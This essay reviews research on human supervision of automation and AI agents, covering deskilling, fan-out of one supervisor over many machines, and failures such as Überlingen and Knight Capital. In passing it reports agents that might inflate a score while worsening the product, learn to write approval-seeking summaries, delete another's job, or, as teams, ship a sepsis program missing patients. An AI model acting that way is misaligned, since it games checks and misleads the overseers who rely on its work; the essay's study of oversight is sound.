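A person taking over needs to understand the situation and be able to act on it easily. Some participants wanted to return to the step where the agent went wrong, change it and continue from there. Others wanted to propose an alternative when the agent asked for approval, instead of only accepting or refusing. The operators of Brooks's mechanical arm had a similar difficulty, because by the time they wanted to take over, the control stick no longer matched the arm's position.

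A display with all these features may still not work. The version that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested listed assumptions and linked to evidence, yet people still missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers. The most promising change is probably to reserve the green tick for requirements that something other than the agent has checked, and to show the rest as unchecked. People would then at least have some idea of which test to run next.

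Researchers often measure situation awareness by freezing a simulation, hiding the displays and asking people what is going on. A company could test its handovers in a similar way, by stopping an agent partway through a job in a copy of the real system and giving the display to an employee who hasn't been watching. She would have to explain what the agent has done, what is missing and what will happen in the next hour before she touches anything.

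## Skill, training and the organisation around the supervisor

A handover display can show the shop owner that 4,000 names are missing, but she still has to know how to put them back. If an agent has managed her lists for two years, she may have forgotten how, and an assistant she hired last month may never have learned.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in process plants. Her five-page paper contains no experiment. It makes an argument, which has four steps:

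- Designers automate what they can and leave people the tasks they can't think how to automate, such as taking over when something goes wrong.
- A takeover demands more skill than routine work, because the process is already behaving abnormally.
- Skill needs practice, and the routine work that used to provide it now belongs to the machine.
- The first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand, so they can live on their old skills. Their successors can't.

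Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training.

She expected the third step to affect both manual skill and knowledge. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, in a few moves, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate. Without practice, the gain and timing of an operator's actions deteriorate first, so a veteran who takes over after years of watching may make the process oscillate and not know whether the fault or their own clumsiness is the cause. Knowledge fades because people recall best what they use often. It also develops only through use, with feedback on whether it worked.

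The third step would be wrong if well-learned skills last without practice, or if watching the machine is enough practice. The fourth step is harder to test, because studying veterans can't show what their successors will lack. Bainbridge mentioned the fourth step only as "some concern".

### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, and all had learned to fly by hand. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off and without the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to move the controls.

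The pilots had kept most of their manual flying skill. Without either aid, they went off course in one of 48 attempts during the arrival, though they missed 15% of their assigned speeds and 10% of their altitudes. Their cognitive skills had held up less well. When they had to navigate without the computer that tracks the route, nearly all could still tune the old radio beacons, but seven misplaced the point for abandoning the approach by two nautical miles or more, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot avoided every such error.

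The researchers also blocked the probes that measure airspeed, a failure like the one that began the Air France accident. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning went off, and half the group set it off at least four times.

Bainbridge's worry therefore seems better founded for knowledge than for manual control. This is a problem for people who supervise AI agents, because almost all of their work is planning, keeping track and diagnosing faults.

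However, the experiment can't prove that the pilots had lost skill, because the researchers had no earlier scores for them and no comparison group that had always navigated by hand. The copilot carried out routine tasks on request but had instructions not to give advice or point out problems, which made the test harder than a real flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. This could mean that following the automation closely preserves skill, or only that inattentive pilots navigate worse. Casner and colleagues cautioned that their results might not hold for pilots who get less training in hand flying, which is Bainbridge's fourth step.

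### Colonoscopy before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) did have earlier scores. It studied 19 experienced doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The software then switched on or off automatically, depending on the date.

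| Period | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| About three months before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| About three months after, with the software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| About three months after, with the software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is unlikely to be chance. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of similar clinics working without the software over the same months, so it can't show what would have happened without it. The researchers adjusted for the patients' age, sex and symptoms, but other things had changed too. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and did 74% more colonoscopies in the second period. Busier doctors may spend less time on each patient, and the researchers had no record of how long the inspections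 took.

The last row of the table adds to the doubt. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas slightly less often than before it was introduced. That difference could be due to chance. If it wasn't, either doctors had lost more skill than the software could make up for, or something else had made adenomas harder to find in the second period.

Three months also seems a short time for an experienced doctor to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to the software become less motivated and less focused when it is off. If so, they may still have the skill but use less of it.

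A Norwegian trial gives some support to that reading. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before, during and after a period with similar software. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before that period and 27.2% after it. These results are compatible with a modest loss, but probably not with one as large as in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, so any effect may disappear once the software is gone. But the software hadn't improved the experienced Norwegian doctors' results even while they were using it, so they may never have come to rely on it.

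*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. One study is not enough to establish that AI makes experienced doctors worse.

### Programmers who learn with AI

Studies of beginners are a better test of Bainbridge's fourth step, and researchers can randomly assign beginners to work with or without AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers who had never used a particular Python library. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with the library, and half could ask an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

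The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the others averaged 67%. The AI group was about two minutes faster, but that difference could be due to chance. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a supervisor needs most.

Programmers who had the assistant do everything averaged 39%, while those who asked it only about concepts averaged 65% and took less than three minutes longer. A few who had it write the code and then asked it questions about that code averaged 86%. The groups were very small, and because people chose their own methods, the higher scores may reflect the programmers' curiosity rather than their method.

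In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of noughts and crosses. Half used a coding agent that edited their files, and half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write the code themselves. The agent's users produced more accurate games but understood their own code much less. One student said, "I didn't have to think at all." When the agent's users later had to add features without it, they did little better than the others, even though they started from better code.

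Students who reviewed the agent's changes and accepted them file by file understood more than those who accepted every change automatically, but less than the average student who had written the code.

The agent also hid differences in ability. Students with stronger backgrounds who used it understood their code better, but their games were no more accurate than those of weaker students. An employer who judged them by the finished games couldn't have told who was able to supervise the agent.

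Time spent on the task may explain part of such results. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of students who worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their code immediately afterwards, compared with 48% of those who used it. But on one of the tasks, the students without AI had worked for nearly twice as long. An employer who introduces AI to save time will probably also remove that extra practice.

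Other trials found no loss. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of such trials, describes one with 275 participants in which AI raised scores on an exercise and made almost no difference to scores on a later test taken without it. AI can also teach if the person keeps doing the work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by nearly one standard deviation.

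All these experiments are short, and they measure a failure to learn, which can do as much damage as forgetting. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, similarly argues that companies that stop hiring junior developers now will have no senior ones in five to ten years, when they may need them to check what agents produce.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

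Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who hand work to agents get less practice at weighing evidence and doubting conclusions, and so become less able to judge what the agents do. Tired supervisors could also make the agents worse. If developers train an agent on their approvals, it may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries because those get approved.

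They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks her to authorise steps in a plan already under way. Agents also change so quickly that habits learned with one may not suit the next.

The paper's claim combines two effects: people who delegate work get less practice at it, and overseeing agents itself weakens judgment. The experiments on learners support the first. For the second, people become less careful during a long session, but that doesn't show a lasting loss of judgment. The paper's evidence comes mostly from people using AI to write, code or make decisions. It doesn't include a study that followed supervisors of agents for months to see whether they caught fewer errors.

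The counterargument is that directing agents is a skill of its own. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Users who seemed to be novices at the task reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Working in software mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

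One weakness of these figures is that Claude rated both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, so a user whose session went well may have looked more expert. The figures also don't measure learning. Taken at face value, they fit Bainbridge's argument quite well. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who knows no Python but notices that a program mishandles an unusual month-end case. She presumably learned about such cases by closing accounts herself. If an agent does that work for her successors, they will have to learn about them some other way.

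Oversight may build or weaken skill depending on whether supervisors get feedback. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues improved after they saw how their earlier solutions performed, but previous experience with AI agents gave them no advantage. Ordinary use may teach people little about catching errors because they rarely find out which ones they missed.

### What aviation and nuclear power built

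Airlines and nuclear plants take responsibility for their operators' skill rather than leaving it to the individual. Accidents fell over the decades in which airlines adopted the measures below, but they introduced several at around the same time and aircraft also improved, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

Licensing sets a minimum level of skill and requires people to maintain it. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer published an experiment in which they trained pilots, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand skills lasted well, but they were significantly worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of their position. American rules reflect that difference. A pilot who has not flown for nearly two years may still fly alone by sight, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months. American nuclear operators hold a licence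 for a particular plant, and to keep it active they must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months.

**Simulators** let people practise failures too rare or dangerous to practise on the real machine, but only those that someone has thought to include. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, its operators' training simulator couldn't show the water level rising while the pressure fell, the combination that misled them. The United States later required simulators that match the operators' own control room. Even good equipment may not help if the exercises are too familiar. Of the 16 pilots Casner and colleagues tested, seven said that their airline's training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the failures no better than the other nine. Bainbridge had recommended teaching general strategies, using faults known to the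 trainer but not the trainee.

**Crew resource management** is training in how a crew shares information, divides work and challenges mistakes. It grew out of several accidents. In one, at Portland, Oregon, in 1978, an airliner ran out of fuel while the captain concentrated on a landing gear problem. The other crew members knew that fuel was low but didn't warn him forcefully enough. In 2001 Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of this training. Crews generally liked it, learned from it and behaved differently afterwards, but the reviewers couldn't establish whether it made flying safer.

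**Confidential reporting** lets one crew learn from another's near miss. In 1977, eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. They closed off the leak in time, but the lesson never reached the crew at Three Mile Island. American aviation had set up a reporting system in 1976. Pilots report to NASA, which removes their names, and the regulator generally doesn't punish an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports show what kinds of failure occur but not how common they are.

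**Certification** applies to the equipment. A manufacturer has to show that a failure that would destroy an airliner is extremely improbable, usually about once in a billion flying hours. The calculation may depend on what the crew will do. Before two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly counter an unwanted movement of the tail, but it hadn't tested them with all the alerts that a failed sensor would set off.

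### What users of AI agents have

Users of general-purpose agents have a few partial equivalents:

| Safeguard | Nearest equivalent | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Optional certificates in AI skills | A required test of catching errors, and a rule about recent practice |
| Simulator training | Copies of a system where an agent can do no harm | Regular exercises with planted failures |
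| Crew resource management | Review of an agent's code by a colleague | Training in how to challenge the agent, and a partner for people who work alone |
| Confidential reporting | Public complaints and developers' own accounts of incidents | A neutral body that protects the person who reports |
| Certification | Developers' tests of their agents | An outside check of the agent together with a typical supervisor |

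Employers already value AI certificates. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), 1,725 people with hiring experience compared invented CVs, and mentioning AI skills raised the chance of an interview by 8 to 15 percentage points. The study measured employers' beliefs, which may have little to do with how well candidates supervise an agent. A useful test of supervision would have to include work without the agent, or errors planted in the agent's work, because work finished with the agent's help hides weak understanding.

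Medicine is somewhat further ahead in training. Pedersen and colleagues note that the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum for the safe use of AI.

Practice without AI is the most common recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues want people to do the underlying task regularly by themselves, and the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* says employers should require this, as airlines do of pilots. It should be a requirement because many airlines allowed the pilots in the 747 experiment to switch the automation off for practice, but few ever switched off all of it. Employers would also have to decide which skills to preserve. For a programmer who supervises agents, finding faults without help is probably more important than remembering the exact wording of commands.

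Simulator training may be the easiest of these measures to copy, because a duplicate of a company's software costs far less than a flight simulator. The company could use the duplicate to replay a real incident, such as the one in which an agent tried to delete a job that might have belonged to someone else, and see whether the supervisor notices the mistake. She would learn straight away what she had missed. Pilots have to qualify again before flying a different type of aircraft. Similarly, a supervisor may need to repeat the exercise whenever an update changes the model behind her agent, since the new model may fail in ways she has never practised.

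## One supervisor, many machines

A company that has trained a good supervisor will want her to oversee as many machines as she can. That number depends on how long each machine can run without her and how much of her time it takes when she has to step in.

### The fan-out formula

In 2003 Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, imagined a simple robot crossing a field of rocks and trees. The user gives it a compass direction, and it drives until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits. Its neglect time (NT) is how long it keeps making acceptable progress after the user turns to something else. The interaction time (IT) is how long she needs to get it going again. Fan-out (FO) is the number of such robots that one person can keep working:

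FO = NT / IT + 1

If each robot runs for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, the supervisor can attend to four others while the first runs, so the fan-out is 5.

A higher fan-out doesn't always mean that more work gets done. For example, halving a robot's speed raises its fan-out because the robot takes roughly twice as long to hit something. A more capable robot may also need more complicated instructions, so interaction time grows along with neglect time.

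Olsen and Goodrich split the interaction into four parts: choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, deciding what it should do, and telling it. They thought understanding the situation probably limited fan-out most, because the user has to do it again every time she switches robots. Software can choose the next robot for her, but it may choose badly. In their example, a security guard's screen shows whichever camera has detected the most movement, so during a windstorm the guard mostly sees trees.

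### Drones that wait

The formula assumes that no robot ever has to wait. In practice two may need help at once, or the supervisor may not notice that one has a problem. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added the waiting time (WT):

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With 5 minutes of waiting, the fan-out in the example falls from 5 to 3. The extra term is a penalty for the time a machine spends performing badly. It isn't a literal count of the supervisor's minutes, because she can help another machine while the first one waits. Cummings and Mitchell meant the result as an upper limit on how many machines someone could control, not a prediction.

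They tested the idea on 12 people, most of them serving or trainee officers, who each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. The drones flew themselves along planned routes. The operator had to change the plans when something unexpected happened, seven times in one 30-minute session and 13 times in the other. Three people used each of four versions of the software.

Drones waited longest when nobody had noticed a problem. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds in a queue behind another drone and 82 seconds while the operator worked out a solution. In the busier session, including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The 36% reduction was for management by exception, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Operators had less to do in this version,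 but they still overlooked drones that needed a new plan.

People struggled with a version designed to protect them from overload by highlighting periods when several drones would need attention and suggesting schedule changes. They became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones.

With only three people per version, these percentages are imprecise. The researchers also inferred attention from mouse clicks, so they would have counted someone who was still working out which drone to help as not having noticed the problem. The 264 seconds may include some of this thinking time.

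Even without waits, the original formula gives too high a number of machines because it leaves the supervisor no spare time. Five machines that each need 5 minutes in every 25 keep her busy 100% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance got significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Under that limit she could supervise three machines, which would take 60% of her time.

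One reason to leave a supervisor some slack is that requests queue while she is busy. In a standard model, where requests arrive at random and some take much longer than others, the average wait for her help is the average handling time multiplied by u/(1 − u), where u is the share of time she is busy. If requests take five minutes on average, the average wait is 5 minutes when she is busy half the time, about 12 minutes at 70% and 45 minutes at 90%. With only a few machines, the queue can't grow that long, because a machine that is already waiting makes no new requests, but the wait still rises faster than the workload.

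### Remote help for driverless taxis

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has far more machines per person. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that on 17 February the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per assistant, although some were presumably parked or charging. Waymo keeps its actual staffing ratio confidential. The fleet has since grown. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November a recall of all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless cars.

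The ratio can be this high because the assistants don't watch the cars. A car that may need help, such as with getting around an obstacle, sends a request to a qualified assistant who is free. The assistant usually handles it in seconds and moves on to another car's request. The car remains in control throughout and can reject the assistant's advice. Waymo wrote in a letter to Senator Edward Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an assistant answers. Continuous monitoring takes much more attention. Researchers at Coventry University concluded that one person could supervise about five self-driving vehicles without being overwhelmed.

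The ratio of cars to assistants reveals little about how often the cars need help. By the fan-out formula, an assistant who spends 20 seconds on each request can serve 43 cars if each runs for 14 minutes between requests. The same ratio would fit cars that need help once a week and assistants who are mostly idle. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their vehicles get help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

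A car that stays in control can still follow bad advice. The senator's office cites an NTSB investigation that found a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

The formula also assumes that the machines are independent, so their requests are spread over time. On 20 December 2025 a power failure put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it's safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the requests came in faster than the assistants could answer them.

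In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m. and that some cars stood at junctions waiting for a reply. It suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., its cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some because of ordinary traffic or other causes. If 500 cars had each sent a request at the same moment that took 20 seconds to answer, 70 assistants would have needed more than two minutes to answer them all, and by then the first cars might have reached another dark junction.

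Waymo's main remedy for the queue was to reduce the number of questions its cars ask, although more assistants would also have shortened it. Waymo can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars enough context to cross more junctions without asking. Zoox, another taxi company, said in its reply to Markey that it can take some of its taxis out of service when its assistants are overloaded.

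Neither measure deals with cars that block one another. A commentary from Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if an assistant handles each car separately.

### Coding agents in parallel

People who use AI agents have begun to supervise several at once. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, describes Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro. He usually has three or four Claude Code sessions running in auto mode and checks on them when he needs to. One night he left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., and in the morning he had three proposed code changes to review.

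According to Vorwerck, Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. This would greatly increase fan-out if review time stayed the same. If an agent runs for 30 minutes and its work takes 10 minutes to review, one person can supervise four agents. If it ran for 270 minutes and the review still took 10, she could supervise 28.

But an agent that works nine times as long usually produces more to review. If the review also takes nine times as long, it lasts 90 minutes and the fan-out is still four. More generally, if every hour of an agent's work needs r hours of review, then

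FO = 1 / r + 1

The formula no longer depends on the length of the run. Longer runs let one person supervise more agents only if review time grows more slowly than running time. Zhou's team gives its overnight agents tasks of this kind, in which the agent tries to improve a numerical score that shows whether it is making progress. Someone still has to check that the agent hasn't raised the score in a way that makes the product worse.

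A user can also raise her apparent fan-out by reviewing less. If she cuts the 10-minute review to one minute, the original formula gives a limit of 31 agents, but it has no term for the errors she misses.

Neglect time is the hardest quantity to measure, because an agent may still look productive after it has gone wrong. Olsen and Goodrich noticed the same problem with robots, which can approach a target quickly while driving into a dead end. Suppose a coding agent misunderstands its task ten minutes into a seven-hour run, and the user finds out in the morning. She may think she safely left it alone for seven hours, but its neglect time was ten minutes. The remaining 6 hours and 50 minutes were wait time, which ended when she noticed the error. If she also misses the error in review, the wait could last for months.

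*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a doctoral dissertation, argues that older fan-out models are too optimistic partly because their measure of neglect time mixes the robot's ability with the user's behaviour. Users leave a robot alone for as long as they think it can work unattended, so neglect time measured from their habits reflects their trust in the robot, which could be mistaken.

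An agent that has misunderstood its task won't ask for help, so a user with four agents can't rely on the one that most needs her attention to interrupt her.

### Teams with nobody in charge of safety

Another way to save the user's attention is to have one agent manage the others, so that the user gives one instruction and reviews one result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects safety by giving the same programming jobs to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight coders. It repeated the comparison with five of Anthropic's Claude models.

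In one job, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions called for a program that would catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because catching that many cases in the test would have cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more.

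The teams' programs missed more sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team. The gap was about 35 points with two other models, and 5 points or less with the two weakest of these models. On a second job, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't infer how safely a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on another job.

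Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group fail to deal with something that each would have dealt with alone. The manager had divided the sepsis program into eight parts. Coders concentrated on their own parts, so the teams were less likely to run the whole program on real data and discover that it was missing patients, and less likely to try to fix the fault when they did discover it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams, but the evidence is correlational because nobody randomly assigned teams to test their programs. In the news job, the same behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one model.

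The researchers then tried to close the gap. Airlines train crews to challenge one another's mistakes, but having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some teams. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole program's safety didn't reliably work either.

Making one coder responsible was more effective. This safety lead could change any coder's files and had to ensure that the finished program was safe. On its own, this change gave uneven results. The most reliable arrangement added a written safety specification, which the manager gave to all the coders before they started. With every model, it brought the teams back to the level of a single agent in the sepsis job. In the news job, it came close with four of the five models and fell 8 points short with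 the other.

The experiment covered only Claude models, and because no person supervised the teams, it can't show whether a human supervisor would have noticed the missed patients. But a user who reviewed the eight parts separately could easily have approved them all, because the failure appeared only when the parts ran together. Either the user has to test the whole program, or she has to give an agent that job and the power to change the other agents' work.

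## Events faster than a person can respond

Testing the whole sepsis program would protect patients only if it happened before a hospital started using the program. Some failures cause harm before anyone could run a test, read an alarm or answer an approval prompt. Engineers handle such failures by letting a machine act first and setting rules for when people may step in.

### Thirty minutes without an operator

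A nuclear reactor has a protection system that monitors quantities such as pressure and coolant flow, and automatically shuts the reactor down if one of them passes a set limit. At Three Mile Island this took seconds. The encyclopedia entry *Reactor protection system* describes a design in which independent channels measure each quantity, and any two of them together can trigger a shutdown. With three or more channels, a single faulty sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one.

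A reactor still gives off heat after it shuts down, so the plant has to keep cooling it. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects the plant to do this without operators' help for about 30 minutes. That period starts when the control room receives the signal that a safety system is needed, according to ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024). Western European regulators have agreed on a similar rule for reactors, but their period starts at the fault itself. A US standard listed by GlobalSpec gives criteria for calculating response times, which help designers decide whether an action can be manual or must be automatic.

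ONR's reason for the 30-minute figure is that people make most mistakes just after an event begins, when they are stressed, face many alarms and don't yet understand what has happened. It did not get the figure by measuring how fast operators work. The rule also makes designers provide enough equipment, such as a large enough supply of cooling water, to last through that period.

Operators may start a safety system early or step in if it fails, but they should not be able to switch off or turn down a system that is responding correctly. The crew at Three Mile Island did this when they cut back the emergency cooling water.

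### The time-to-harm test

The stages in ONR's guide lead to a test that applies outside nuclear power too. A person can be the safeguard against a failure only if

time until the harm is irreversible > time to detect + time to decide + time to act + time for the action to work

Suppose a tank will overflow 40 minutes after a valve fails. The alarm sounds after 2 minutes, the operator needs 15 minutes to find the cause and 10 to reach the valve and close it, and the flow takes another 3 minutes to stop. That takes 30 minutes in total, so she prevents the overflow. If the alarm sounds after 15 minutes instead, the same response takes until minute 43, and the tank overflows.

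A cautious designer wouldn't rely on the operator even with the early alarm. ONR would normally allow at least 30 minutes for noticing the alarm and finding the cause, which brings the total to 45 minutes, so the plant would need a valve that closes automatically.

ONR accepts shorter times for some simple jobs. A crane driver, for example, is already in control of the load, can easily see when something is wrong, and always has the same remedy of stopping the crane.

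### Taking the controls from a pilot

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have passed out, become disoriented or fixed their attention on a target. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The company helped develop the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which compares the aircraft's path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up at 5 g. The pilot can override it.

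A warning can't help an unconscious pilot, and a conscious one would need it early enough to respond. But fighter pilots often fly towards the ground on purpose and pull up in time, so many early warnings would be false. Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight* explains that engineers avoided false alarms by making the system wait until the last moment. By then it is too late for a person to understand the danger and recover, so the software has to take control, usually for a second or less. Reacting faster than a pilot therefore also makes the system more accurate, because it can wait until there is little doubt that the aircraft will otherwise crash.

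Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups in testing without a failure. That record is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.2%. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s in service since late 2014. This count leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent, so it doesn't give a success rate. But at least one of the saves is hard to dispute, because the student pilot had lost consciousness and came round when the aircraft was already recovering.

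### When the pilot must ignore the controller

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which gives instructions but leaves the flying to the pilots. At cruising altitude, it issues an instruction about 35 seconds before two aircraft would meet. The units on the two aircraft coordinate, so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The designers expected pilots to respond within five seconds, which is enough time to follow the instruction but not to discuss it with an air traffic controller.

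On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was covering two screens without his usual visual conflict warning or a working telephone. The table is based on *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency, and *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* by the FAA, the American aviation regulator.

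| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| About 35 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The 757 starts down, and the Tupolev keeps descending |
| 29 | The controller, unaware of the TCAS instructions, repeats his own |
| 13 | The 757's crew reports a "TCAS descent", but the controller doesn't notice the message |
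| 5 | The Tupolev's copilot points out for the second time that TCAS says "climb" |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board |

Both crews were following the procedures they had learned. The Tupolev's manual gave priority to the controller, while the 757's operator taught its pilots to obey TCAS. The aircraft would probably have missed each other if both crews had used the same rule, whichever it was. The Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet, so it would have passed well below the 757 if the 757 had stayed level as the controller expected.

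TCAS is a good choice for the common rule, however, because it gives an instruction only when the normal means of keeping aircraft apart have failed, and because the controller may not know which instruction each crew has received. In October 2002 the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller instructs otherwise, unless doing so would be too dangerous. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets worldwide aviation standards, strengthened its procedures accordingly from November 2003.

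The danger was already known from a near-collision in January 2001, when a Japanese 747 followed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend instead of a TCAS instruction to climb. It nearly hit a DC-10 that was following a TCAS instruction to descend. According to the FAA, the recommendations from the investigation into this incident came out a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

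Computers can trade shares so quickly that a firm may lose a fortune before its staff find a fault. Stock exchanges halt trading after sudden price movements, which gives people time to work out what is happening. Brokers also use pre-trade limits, which block an order from reaching the market if it would take the firm past a set amount.

The American broker Knight Capital lacked effective limits of this kind. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician forgot to copy new code to one of eight servers in July 2012. The old code on that server no longer detected when it had filled a customer's order, so when the market opened on 1 August it kept sending more orders. Knight made 4 million trades in 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders, and it lost more than $460 million as a result.

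An internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody had designed these as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Senior staff then saw a large position building on a monitoring screen. The screen didn't show the limits, lagged when trading was heavy and couldn't stop any orders. In one attempted fix, the staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began to fail in the same way.

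The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. Knight built up positions worth about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic limit would have stopped the orders in about a second, and nobody would have had to find the faulty server first.

A trading halt would have been less dependable. The SEC links Knight's trades to price movements of more than 5% in 75 of the 154 stocks, so halts triggered by large movements could have missed many of the others. A rule the SEC adopted in 2010 required brokers to have pre-trade controls, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty for breaking it, according to the SEC's 2013 press release.

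### When the automatic function is wrong

Automatic action can also cause accidents. Boeing added a function called MCAS to the 737 MAX to improve its handling. When a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but a high reading from either one could activate MCAS. If the pilots reversed the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the tail again five seconds later.

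The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the two crashes that followed. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, one sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered it each time until the last few. On an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the crew apparently switched off the motor that moved the tail but still had to pull hard to keep the nose up. Based on the flight data, they seem to have switched the motor back on shortly before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

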